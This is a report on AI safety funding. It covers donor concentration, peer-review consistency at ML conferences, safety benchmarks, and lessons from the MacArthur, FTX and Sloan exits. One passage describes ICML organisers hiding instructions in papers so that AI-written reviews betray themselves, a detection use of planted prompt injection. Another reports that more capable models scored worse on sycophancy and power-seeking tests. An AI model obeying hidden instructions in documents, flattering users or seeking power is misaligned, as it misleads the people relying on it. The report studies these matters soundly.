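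The sums could be large enough for this to matter. If Anthropic's founders provided $2.4 billion a year for AI safety and other giving stayed at $1.6 billion, they would supply 60% of the field's philanthropic money. If they provided about $1.1 billion, their share would be 40%.

Organisations differ on whether to accept donations from employees of AI companies. METR's written rule seems to allow gifts from AI-company employees who are neither executives nor people it works with directly on major risk decisions. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, refuses personal donations from employees of the companies developing the most advanced AI.

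A research group can refuse a donor more easily if it has others. Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from Facebook shares, so METR and similar groups have had another funder to turn to. If Anthropic's donors come to dominate, a group that refuses them may have to stay small while its less cautious competitors hire. Grants from governments and from foundations with no connection to the AI industry would help.

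Donors can also give through a pooled fund, whose staff choose the recipients. This stops a donor from punishing a group for a single report, but the staff still know which donors they hope will give again next year, and may know them personally. Karnofsky co-founded what is now Coefficient Giving, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined. People who share friends and assumptions can overlook the same problem even when none of them funds the others.

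A group that accepts a gift of shares should sell them promptly so that its reserves don't depend on the share price of the company it is meant to judge. It can also insist on a grant agreement that lets it publish without the donor's approval. It can ask for several years' money at once, since a director who already has, say, three years of salaries in the bank can more easily risk offending people.

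There is little direct evidence so far that AI-company wealth has changed what safety groups conclude. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. A funder might also reject PauseAI because it thinks the group's campaigns won't work, and a single rejection isn't enough to tell which reason applied. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety regulation. That counts against the idea that company money only buys leniency, although a company can sincerely support some rules and still prefer that nobody study stricter ones.

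Medicine has much better data. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues compared manufacturer-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded by other sources. The manufacturer-funded studies were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions, and the usual measures of bias in their methods didn't explain the difference. A manufacturer that sponsors a trial of its own product has more control than an engineer who donates to a charity, so the effect in AI safety could well be smaller. But it would also be harder to see, because safety groups choose their own questions and no regulator requires them to register studies in advance.

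Researchers could start measuring now whether donors' interests affect which groups grow. Before most of the Anthropic money arrives in 2027, they could sort each group's published recommendations into those that would bind AI companies by law and those that companies could adopt voluntarily. If groups that recommended binding laws then grew much more slowly than others of similar size and track record, donors' interests would be one likely explanation. It would help to know how many of the slower groups had refused the money.

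## Whether research quality falls as a field grows

Newcomers make up most of a fast-growing field, so its average paper will probably get worse, but that alone doesn't make the growth a mistake. People who complain about falling quality may mean that the average work is worse, that the field produces less excellent work in total, or that excellent work is harder to find.

Suppose a field publishes 100 papers a year, 10 of them excellent. It then triples in size, and newcomers write another 200 papers a year, 4 of them excellent. The share of excellent papers falls from 10% to under 5%, but their number rises from 10 to 14 a year. That number would drop below 10 only if the established researchers wrote fewer than 6 excellent papers a year, perhaps because managing newcomers took up their time.

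Suppose that reviewers recommend 70% of the excellent papers and 10% of the rest. Before the expansion they recommend 16 papers, of which 7 (44%) are excellent. Afterwards they recommend about 38, of which about 10 (26%) are excellent. Readers would have good reason to trust a recommendation less, even though the reviewers are as accurate as before.

How much a lower average quality matters depends on the type of research. One good method for detecting deception in AI models could be worth more than a hundred forgettable papers. But a health ministry that commissions a single report on pandemic preparedness is more likely to get a bad one if average quality falls, and a bad report could do harm.

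### Two committees for the same papers

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. Volunteer reviewers score each submission, and more senior reviewers called area chairs recommend which papers to accept. NeurIPS, one of the three main conferences, has twice tested how much these decisions depend on which reviewers a paper gets.

*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the first test. As programme chairs in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence sent about 10% of submissions to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar test from 2021, in which the reviewers didn't know another committee had the same paper.

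| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions to the conference | 1,678 | 9,122 |
| Reviewers | 1,474 | More than 8,000 |
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random choices | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other rejected | About 49% | About 51% |

The committees did better than chance, but a rerun would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues found no evidence that decisions had become more arbitrary as the conference grew more than fivefold. The 2021 figure includes 118 papers that were withdrawn after their first reviews, and it counts them as agreements. Leaving them out raises disagreement to 26.6%, still close to the 2014 result. But the 2014 test covered so few papers that the comparison could have missed a rise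 of several percentage points.

The number of reviewers also grew more than fivefold, so there were about 1.1 submissions per reviewer in both years. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about what happens when reviewers become scarce as a field grows.

Many of the disagreements were about borderline papers. When area chairs in 2021 saw the other committee's reviews, they said in 48% of their answers that the paper could have gone either way. In some cases, though, one committee had noticed an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed.

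The committees agreed even less about the best papers. In 2021 one committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Cortes and Lawrence also looked up citations for the 2014 papers seven years later. Higher review scores didn't predict more citations among the 414 accepted papers, but they predicted somewhat more among the 680 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence could trace, with a correlation of 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

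They concluded that reviewers were good at spotting poor papers and bad at spotting good ones. The difference may be partly statistical, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which makes a relationship harder to detect. But a growing field that relies on conferences to pick out its best work should expect many mistakes.

Neither experiment measured whether the papers themselves had improved or declined. Two committees can agree just as often about a weaker set of submissions.

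### More papers than reviewers can handle

The conferences have grown much faster since then. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) reports that NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025 and 30,709 in 2026. It estimates that reviewing the 2026 submissions took 184,000 hours at two hours per review, or 92 years of full-time work. About three-quarters of that time went to rejected papers.

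ICML, another of the three conferences, received 26,600 valid submissions for 2026, according to *Rejoinder* (2026), part of a published debate about reviewing there. The paper attributes much of the growth in submissions to researchers' use of AI and warns that the supply of qualified reviewers can't keep up. ICLR, the third conference, asks authors to help review, but about a fifth of its 2026 submissions had no author who could do so. *Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) expects reviewers to give each paper less attention because of the reviewing load, and decisions to vary more.

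The best available estimate doesn't yet show a clear increase in arbitrary review decisions as a field grows, though it is reasonable to expect one. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used public scores for 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025, when yearly submissions grew 24-fold. Huang separated the part of each score that a paper's reviewers shared from the part particular to one reviewer, then simulated two committees for each paper. The committees disagreed on 20 to 25% of papers, with no robust trend over the period.

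Huang's method puts disagreement in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment at 21.9%, but the measured figure was 26.6%, so the method probably understates disagreement. When Huang assumed two reviewers per paper throughout, disagreement rose by 0.62 percentage points a year, but including withdrawn papers removed about two-thirds of that rise. Huang works alone and calls the estimates exploratory, and the data end before the 2026 surge.

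AI models now write some peer reviews. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reports that about 21% of reviews at one 2025 conference were probably AI-generated, and that another conference found hundreds of apparently invented citations in papers. In 2026 ICML banned some reviewers from using AI at all and allowed the others limited help from it. The organisers hid instructions in the papers so that a review written by an AI model would contain telltale phrases.

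*Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, a critical blog post about the episode, says that the organisers flagged about 800 reviews by reviewers under the ban and rejected about 500 of those reviewers' own papers, or about 2% of valid submissions. The trap could catch only reviewers who gave the paper directly to a model and failed to remove the phrases, so others probably broke the rule undetected.

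A review with AI-written sentences may still contain a sound judgement, and some reviews written by people are careless. Repeating the two-committee experiment and comparing the decisions would show whether AI use affects reviewers' judgements. According to Huang, the 2014 and 2021 tests remain the only direct measurements.

Conferences are restricting who can submit. For 2027, ICLR will let authors who have never published at a major venue submit only one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. In a simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, this rule saved only about 4% of reviewing time, and authors in their first year led 76% of the papers it blocked. Outsiders working alone on AI safety could not avoid the limit the way trainees often could, by naming an experienced mentor as a co-author.

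One proposal is to have authors rank short summaries of each other's papers, with full reviews only for the most promising 30%. In a simulation, this accepts 95.5% of papers whose true quality is between the top 3% and the top 10%, compared with 74% today, and takes a little over half the time. The result depends on assumptions about how well people can judge summaries, which nobody has tested at these conferences. Researchers whose papers are eliminated early would also get no written comments, which would particularly hurt beginners.

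### New ideas in large fields

A good paper can pass review and still go unnoticed. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied about 90 million papers published in 241 subjects between 1960 and 2014, and the 1.8 billion citations among them. When a subject published more papers in a year, a larger share of new citations went to papers that were already highly cited.

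In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field produced about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it produced 100,000. The less-cited half's share fell from 43.7% to just over 20%.

The most-cited papers also kept their positions for longer in larger subjects. The correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's was about 0.25 for a subject publishing 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one publishing 100,000. A paper that eventually reached the top 0.1% typically took nine years to get there in the smaller subject and less than a year in the larger one, which suggests that papers ignored at first in large subjects rarely became highly cited later.

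Chu and Evans offer two explanations. Readers with too much to read use famous papers to make sense of new ones, so authors have a reason to tie their work to familiar ideas. New ideas that arrive together also compete for attention, and none may get enough to spread through the whole field.

Fields usually get older as they get larger, and age could produce the same pattern. Chu and Evans tried to separate the two in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*. After they adjusted for the year and for lasting differences between subjects, a tenfold increase in papers raised the correlation between yearly rankings by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. A hundredfold increase would then add 0.18, little more than a third of the raw difference between 0.25 and 0.74. Size seems to have a real effect, but one much smaller than the raw difference,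 and Chu and Evans accept that they can't rule out ageing as an explanation.

The main objection is that citations measure attention, which can stay concentrated on a few papers while knowledge advances. Every year since 1982, the most-cited paper in molecular biology has been a 1976 paper describing a method for measuring small amounts of protein. Biologists cite it because they use the method, and Chu and Evans concede that nobody could call molecular biology stagnant.

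They also found that papers in large fields were less "disruptive", meaning that later authors who cited them were more likely to also cite the older work those papers had cited. This evidence is weaker because researchers dispute the measure. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) argues that changes in how scientists cite each other distort it. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) attributes another team's finding of a long decline in disruptiveness to database entries that wrongly list no references. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) defends that finding and points to studies that used other data. The results on citation shares and yearly rankings don't depend on this measure.

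AI safety is still a small field by these standards. Its researchers publish about 1,000 papers a year at the main conferences, and when other fields were that size, their lists of leading papers still changed a lot. But AI safety researchers also compete for attention within machine learning, which is many times larger.

### AI safety papers at the main conferences

For a 2026 classification, an AI model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR from 2019 onwards. It labelled 2,328 as AI safety papers.

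| Year | AI safety papers | All accepted papers | AI safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers accepted each year grew more than 100-fold between 2019 and 2026, even though the last row omits one conference. At two hours per paper, a newcomer in 2022 could have read all of that year's accepted safety papers in about two and a half weeks. Reading the 2026 papers would take a full working year, so researchers now depend on other people's judgement of what to read.

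Dedicated AI safety staff can't account for most of this growth. Between 2022 and 2025 the number of safety papers rose more than 15-fold, while the number of technical staff only doubled. The compilers searched the full texts for links to known safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and found them in 5 of the 9 papers from 2019 but in only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 that they could retrieve. They may have missed about a tenth of the affiliations, too few to change this result much. Most of the new papers came from other machine-learning researchers, some of whom had changed topic while others had probably relabelled existing work.

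Acceptance shows that several reviewers and an area chair thought a paper better than most of that year's submissions. The conferences accept a fairly steady 20 to 30% of submissions, so the standard depends on the quality of the other papers submitted. If every submission got worse, the acceptance rate could stay the same. An accepted paper may also report a result that nobody has repeated, or study a problem with little bearing on catastrophic risk.

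The total is more reliable than the individual acceptance decisions. If different reviewers had rejected half of the 999 papers, they would probably have accepted about as many other safety papers. The larger uncertainty is what counts as AI safety, since the abstract of a paper on reliability or fairness doesn't always show whether the paper qualifies.

Conference papers also leave out much of the field's work. The classification includes 657 papers on interpretability but only 9 on AI control, the subject for which Redwood Research received its largest grant. Many safety researchers publish reports, preprints and blog posts, and some never submit them to a conference.

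ICLR's public data offer an easy way to learn more, because they include scores for rejected papers. Someone could apply the same classification to every submission and compare the scores of safety papers with those of other papers each year. A falling relative score would suggest that safety submissions were getting worse compared with the rest of machine learning. A steady relative score would be less informative, since the quality of both could be falling.

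### Safety tests that track general ability

A well-conducted safety study may add little if building a more capable model would have produced the same improvement. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues looked for this problem in benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models.

They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score that combined its results on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, then measured how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability. A correlation near 100% means the rankings are almost the same, and a negative correlation means more capable models tended to be less safe.

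| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
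| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |

The general capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the first three safety benchmarks tracked capability at least as closely as an ordinary capability test would. A company could report better results on these three without doing any safety research. More capable models did worse on the last two, which gives researchers a stronger reason to work on the behaviours those benchmarks test.

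With only 26 models, the figures in the middle of the table are imprecise. A correlation of 33% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −7% to 64%, and the models weren't independent, since several came from the same families. The contrast between the top and bottom of the table is much more reliable.

A high correlation also doesn't make a benchmark useless. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its results. Across chat models it mostly tracked accuracy, with a correlation of 95.5%, but it may still help a researcher compare two ways of improving the same model.

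These results are now mainly of historical interest, because much stronger models have replaced the ones they describe, such as Llama 2 and Mixtral. Safety research has also moved on to other topics. The classification of conference papers includes 142 on dangerous capabilities, deception and monitoring, which were barely represented at these conferences in the early years. A test of dangerous capabilities is supposed to show when a stronger model becomes more dangerous, so a high correlation with general capability isn't a flaw in such a test.

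Ren and colleagues recommended that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark report its correlation with general capability. Funders could make that a condition of grants for new benchmarks. The calculation uses test results developers often already have, and it would show whether a benchmark measures something that scaling alone won't improve.

### Checking old papers and old grants

The most direct test of rigour would be to repeat a random sample of experiments from several years and see how many give the same result. AI safety seems to have no programme of this kind. Researchers repeat experiments when they have a specific reason to, as they did when different interpretability teams produced conflicting maps of the same model. These replications can correct particular mistakes, but they can't give a failure rate for the whole field.

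*Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) argues that reviewers have too little time and incentive to keep flawed papers out, so conferences should give researchers a place to publish corrections. This would reward work that now brings little credit. But the track wouldn't measure whether quality was falling, because critics would choose papers that already looked suspicious, and a larger field would have more critics.

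Expert ratings are almost as scarce. MATS mentors' ratings of their fellows have held steady, but mentors rate people they chose themselves and may compare them with other recent fellows. No one seems to have had the same experts judge the field's papers from different years by the same standard.

Such a study would be affordable. Three experts could each read all 101 safety papers from 2023 and a random 130 from 2026, mixed together with the dates removed. If the experts were as inconsistent as Arbuzov and colleagues estimate NeurIPS reviewers to be, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in average quality of half a standard deviation. A fall that large would put a typical 2026 paper at about the 31st percentile of the 2023 papers. At two hours per review, the study would take about 1,400 hours and cost roughly $170,000 if an expert costs $250,000 a year.

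The experts would recognise some of the older papers and know what became of them, and a method that was new in 2023 may look obvious now. They should therefore score rigour separately from originality. They should also score relevance to catastrophic risk, though even careful human raters sometimes disagree about it.

Retrospective reviews of grants could cover work that doesn't appear at conferences. The closest thing to such a review for the recent expansion comes from Coefficient Giving's technical team, which judged its own recent grants favourably. In a stronger review, outsiders would score grants from several years, some time after the funding ended, without knowing how highly the grantmaker had rated each proposal.

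The review should also follow rejected applicants, as Cortes and Lawrence did with papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014. They traced 680 of the 1,264 papers and found that 427 of those had appeared at other venues. If a funder's rejected applicants did equally good work with other money, its selection added little. If few produced useful work, the review would still have to determine whether their ideas were poor or they lacked funding.

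Nuclear security and biosecurity would be harder to assess this way, because much of their policy work takes the form of reports, briefings and private advice. A reviewer could check whether a report was accurate, but would have to ask the officials who received it whether it was useful. Some officials may not remember what changed their minds, or may not be free to say.

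## What happens when a major funder leaves

Policy research rarely produces measurable results, so a foundation that wants them may decide to stop funding it. The MacArthur Foundation made that decision about nuclear security in 2021, after almost four decades of grants, and gave its grantees nearly three years to prepare. The FTX Future Fund, a new donor to AI safety and biosecurity, collapsed within days in November 2022, leaving its grantees no time to prepare.

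### Why MacArthur left nuclear security

When Julia Stasch took over MacArthur in 2014, it had 18 programmes. According to Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*, she closed many of them and committed the foundation to "Big Bets", large programmes that would each try to transform a field by a deadline and then end. The nuclear programme's goal, set in 2015, was to stop production of material usable in nuclear weapons and eliminate the world's stockpiles of it by 2025.

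Few people in the field could have expected to achieve MacArthur's goal by its deadline. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, told Inside Philanthropy that experts and policymakers had been working on the same problem since the 1960s. Consultants MacArthur hired in 2017 found no clear way for its grants to achieve the goal in time. MacArthur published their findings in February 2021 and emailed grantees the same month to say it was leaving.

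The consultants' findings don't fully explain the decision, because MacArthur could have chosen a more realistic goal. In the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, Kimball called it puzzling that it hadn't. Joan Rohlfing, president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, pointed to changes in MacArthur's staff. A new president was reviewing the foundation's priorities, and the head of the nuclear programme had left in 2020 to run another funder, so nobody senior remained to argue for nuclear work. Rohlfing was not part of the decision, but her account would explain why MacArthur dropped the whole field instead of only the goal.

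The new president, John Palfrey, argued that a foundation has to end programmes to change with the times and support different people. This policy is reasonable, but it means a research group can lose its largest donor without having done anything wrong.

The MacArthur Foundation committed $30 million to final grants over three years. Its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) covers nearly $26 million of that.

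| Purpose | Amount | Grantees | Evaluators' rating of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring new people and organisations into the field | $5.5 million | 13 | Mixed |
| Challenge the theory of nuclear deterrence | $4.3 million | 5 | Some |
| Reduce the security risks of expanding nuclear power | $3.1 million | 5 | Some |
| Support the field's main organisations | $12.8 million | 10 | Good |

On the evaluators' scale, "mixed" ranks above "some". MacArthur planned to finish in December 2023, and the evaluators date the programme's end to 2024.

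### How much money the field lost

Candid, a nonprofit that collects data on foundations, and the Peace and Security Funders Group, an association of donors, track grants by foundations and public charities for 24 kinds of peace and security work, including nuclear issues. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a 2022 forecasting question, lists the nuclear totals from their Peace and Security Funding Map.

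| Year | Philanthropic funding for nuclear issues |
|---|---|
| 2016 | $45.9 million |
| 2017 | $72.9 million |
| 2018 | $83.7 million |
| 2019 | $49.8 million |
| 2020 | $33.5 million |
| 2021 | $27.2 million |

Funding fell by about two-thirds between 2018 and 2021. But it was already down 60% by 2020, before MacArthur told its grantees it was leaving, so the announcement can't explain most of the drop.

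Part of the 2018 peak may come from multi-year grants that foundations recorded all at once. The 2021 figure was probably incomplete in 2022 because foundations often report their grants late. GiveWell's earlier *Nuclear security* put spending by major American foundations at about $30 million a year, so 2017 and 2018 may have been the unusual years.

Funding after MacArthur's exit can be roughly estimated only by starting from the changes that funders announced. Longview Philanthropy expected to give about $10 million a year to nuclear security, the same as the average of MacArthur's final grants. If those grants made up $10 million of the 2021 total, Longview's money replaced them, and other donors gave as much as before, private funding since 2024 would still be about $27 million a year. But MacArthur's evaluators reported in November 2024 that the field had fewer resources, and Manning's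 account of disarmament groups hardly hiring in 2026 suggests that the money hasn't recovered.

Estimates of MacArthur's importance seem to conflict. Rohlfing, citing the foundation's own figures, said it had supplied about 45% of philanthropic funding for nongovernmental nuclear work. In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, Toma (2022) expected MacArthur's exit to leave a gap of only about $5 million a year, or 11% of the $47 million that private donors were giving.

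Rohlfing's 45% is MacArthur's share before anyone replaces it, while Toma's $5 million is the fall in the whole field's income after a new donor arrives. Toma, who ran the Peace and Security Funders Group, put MacArthur's average giving between 2014 and 2020 at $15 million a year and subtracted the $10 million that Longview expected to give.

They also seem to use different totals. MacArthur's $15 million is 32% of Toma's $47 million but 45% of the $33.5 million that the Funding Map gives for 2020. The foundation may have used the Funding Map's total to get its 45%.

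Longview had no obligation to fund the groups that MacArthur had supported, so those groups could lose up to $15 million a year between them even if the field as a whole lost only $5 million. The Arms Control Association had a budget of $1.6 million and 11.5 full-time staff in 2021, or about $139,000 per employee. At that cost, $15 million would pay for about 108 people and $5 million for about 36.

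### What happened to the groups and their staff

All ten organisations in the last row of the capstone table tried to raise money elsewhere. Nearly half had raised some by the time of the evaluation, but the rest had none, even though this part of the programme got the highest rating. Most of the ten worried about whether they could continue as before. A couple thought their own organisation or the whole field was in crisis, and a couple were confident about the future.

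The damage varied with how much each group had relied on MacArthur. John Tierney, who ran the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, told Inside Philanthropy that his organisation was stable and would adjust. Rachel Bronson of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* called the exit disruptive, though she was grateful for the notice. The Arms Control Association had received $400,000 a year from MacArthur, a quarter of its budget and enough to pay about three of its staff. Toma found that some other groups had few major funders besides MacArthur.

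A few grantees told the evaluators that women and people of colour who had recently entered the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. MacArthur was spending $5.5 million on bringing new people into the field at the time, and its departure made it harder for those people to stay. The evaluators didn't count how many people lost their jobs.

A field that stops recruiting also loses its future mentors. If it can't afford to replace people who leave, then after three years everyone in it has at least three years' experience. It has plenty of experienced people at first, but few juniors to replace them as they retire. The MacArthur Foundation's evaluators noted that the same people had led nuclear security for decades and that newcomers struggled to establish themselves.

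The evaluation is based on 62 interviews with grantees, other funders and outside experts, conducted between December 2022 and July 2024. Grantees may have been reluctant to criticise a foundation that was still paying them, and the interviews ended too soon to record closures a year or two later.

Some contraction may also have been useful. Toma argued that funders sometimes keep a weak organisation alive for years with grants too small for it to do much, and that MacArthur's exit was a chance for some groups to merge or close. Contraction is more likely to help if the remaining funders decide which groups to save. Otherwise, the survivors will be those with the best fundraisers or the richest universities behind them.

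### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year. Its small staff invited anyone to apply for funding for work on the long-term future, including AI safety and biosecurity, and received more than 1,700 applications. They also gave budgets to over 100 regrantors.

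By the end of June, the fund had reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. The staff had chosen 25 of these themselves, for about $73 million. Regrantors accounted for 168, worth $31 million, and the open call for 69, worth $26 million. By September the fund had committed more than $160 million.

In early November FTX's customers tried to withdraw their money and found that much of it was missing. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Some grantees had already hired people or turned down other work because of the promised money. Redwood Research was one of the grantees that never received it.

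The managers of the bankrupt FTX tried to recover money for its creditors from groups that had received their grants. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, later agreed to return about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. A smaller group that had already spent its grant on salaries could hardly have done the same. A repayment claim can therefore be worse than an unpaid grant, because the group has to replace money it has already spent.

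Open Philanthropy invited grantees who had lost FTX funding to apply to it, but it was also short of money. Much of its wealth came from shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, which fell by about three-quarters between September 2021 and early November 2022. After FTX failed, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in this area while it reconsidered its standards. Both main donors' fortunes were near their lowest point in the same month, even though they had made their money in different industries.

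### Fraud and fast grantmaking

A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023 for taking his customers' money. That crime would also have destroyed a fund that made grants slowly and carefully, so the Future Fund's collapse is no evidence that using regrantors or deciding quickly led it to choose bad projects. The fund lasted only nine months, which is too short to judge most of the research it paid for.

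Speed did increase the number of people affected, because a fund that had made 50 grants by November would have broken fewer promises than one that had made several hundred. The Future Fund also committed money before it had the cash, so a grantee with a signed agreement still depended on FTX's survival. A funder can avoid this by moving the full amount into a separate account before it announces the grant to the applicant. This takes no more of the grantmaker's time, so decisions can still be quick.

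However, a separate account wouldn't protect stolen money. American bankruptcy law lets creditors pursue some payments made in the years before a company failed, including some gifts to charities. One commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* suggested that things could have gone quite differently if people had saved much of the FTX money for later. Saving it would have kept some groups from using it to expand, but creditors could have claimed the savings more easily than money that charities had already spent.

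A grantee can do little to detect fraud by a donor. It can ask where the donor's money comes from and whether independent auditors have checked the business, but Bankman-Fried also deceived professional investors who had far more staff. Most groups can best protect themselves by spending each grant more slowly than they receive it and by not relying on one donor.

Creditors clawed back Future Fund grants, but gifts of AI company shares don't carry the same legal risk. A donor told Transformer that nobody could claw back gifts of shares that employees had legitimately earned, even if the whole AI industry collapsed. This is right about money that groups have already received, but it doesn't protect a group that has hired people because it expects another gift next year.

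### The Sloan Foundation's exit from biosecurity

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation began funding biosecurity in 2000, before the anthrax letters, and spent more than $40 million on it over about a decade. It supported policy research on bioterrorism and early work on stopping people from ordering dangerous DNA by mail. Sloan generally plans for its programmes to end, and it closed this one after the American government began spending billions of dollars a year on biodefence.

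The government spent many times what Sloan had, but mostly on laboratory research, drugs and vaccines. Independent policy groups still needed private donors. One group Sloan had supported, now the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, spent those years under a large hospital system in Pittsburgh. Open Philanthropy gave it $16 million in 2017, about six years after Sloan left.

| | MacArthur in nuclear security | FTX Future Fund | Sloan in biosecurity |
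|---|---|---|---|
| Share of private funding | About 32% to 45% | Uncertain, but probably one of the two largest funders in its areas in 2022 | Probably the largest |
| Notice | Nearly three years | None | Time-limited programme |
| What protected grantees | $30 million in final grants, plus their own reserves | Their own reserves, minus any repayments | Universities and hospitals behind some of them |
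| Replacement funders | Longview, and new donors for nearly half of the main organisations | Open Philanthropy and others, for some grantees | The government for laboratories, and Open Philanthropy later for policy work |

Advance notice helped MacArthur's grantees plan, but it couldn't create new donors. Carnegie Corporation of New York, another major nuclear funder, has said that a growing number of foundations are interested in nuclear security. Yet all peace and security work received only about $435 million in 2019, and about 11% of that already went to nuclear issues. In 2011, a biosecurity group could at least look for a role in a growing government programme, but disarmament groups often oppose official policy, so they can't expect a defence ministry to fund them.

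### When a two-year grant ends

Suppose a research group has 20 experienced people and costs $5 million a year to run, which steady donors cover. It then wins a two-year grant of $10 million and hires another 20 people at $250,000 each per year. If the recruits learn as fast as those in the earlier example of a growing laboratory, each adds a net 0.3 of an experienced researcher's work in the first year.

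The recruits add the equivalent of 6 researcher-years in the first year and 20 in the second, or 26 in total. If the funder doesn't renew the grant, the group goes back to 20 people just after the recruits have become fully productive. If it takes three years in the field to become a mentor, none of the recruits will have become one by then.

If the group had spent the same $10 million on ten recruits for four years, it would have added 3 researcher-years in the first year and 10 in each of the next three, or 33 in total. The slower plan produces about 27% more research for the same money and gives the group two more years to find another donor. But it adds only 13 researcher-years by the end of the second year, fewer than the faster plan, which matters if the research is urgent.

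A reserve gives the larger group less time than it might expect. Suppose it has $2.5 million in the bank, enough to cover six months' spending before it grew. After the grant ends, the group spends $10 million a year and receives $5 million, so the reserve could still keep everyone employed for six months. But if the group owes each departing recruit three months' pay, it has to set aside $1.25 million, which leaves only three months to replace the grant before it must dismiss people.

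The funder could solve much of this problem at no extra cost by announcing its renewal decision six months before the grant ends. If the answer is no, the recruits would have six months on full pay to look for other jobs. Providing the same time from its own reserve would cost the group $2.5 million. The recruits would do less research in those months, but they would be less likely to run out of money and leave the field.

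A funder that decides after 18 months whether to renew a new group's two-year grant has less evidence, and might refuse a group that would have shown good results by month 24. It could instead extend the grant by six months whenever it is undecided, which in this example would also cost $2.5 million.

### Donors who own the same shares

AI safety depends more on one funder than nuclear security depended on MacArthur. If the rough estimates for 2026 are right, Coefficient Giving provides about three-quarters of philanthropic AI safety funding. The new donors could reduce that share but make the field depend on a single industry.

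In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026), a co-founder of Manifund, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose, say, 80% of their value or revenue within two years. Chen collected replies from about five people who know the field. One had got an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude and thought the true figure was, if anything, higher. These are guesses, but even a 10% chance is high enough for a group to plan for.

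Chen also asks how many donors such a crash would affect. Anthropic's founders and employees and the OpenAI Foundation would lose money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund might too. *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (Shapira, 2026) reports that Jaan Tallinn led an early investment round in Anthropic and is one of its largest shareholders. Chen suspects that both Tallinn and Coefficient Giving's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, have a lot of money in AI. The share price of Meta, which Moskovitz co-founded, now depends partly on its spending on AI.

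Anthropic has committed $150 million to place 1,000 fellows in nonprofits, but TNW, a technology news site, points out that this money comes from the same source as gifts from Anthropic's founders and employees. A group with five donors may therefore have only one independent source of income.

Suppose Anthropic's founders give $2.4 billion a year to AI safety, everyone else gives $1.6 billion, and every donor gives a fixed share of their wealth each year. An 80% fall in Anthropic's shares would cut the founders' giving to $480 million and the field's total from $4 billion to about $2.1 billion, a fall of 48%. If the other donors also lost 40% of their wealth, the total would be about $1.4 billion, 64% below the original $4 billion. The field would have less money than it has today, after hiring people for a budget of $4 billion.

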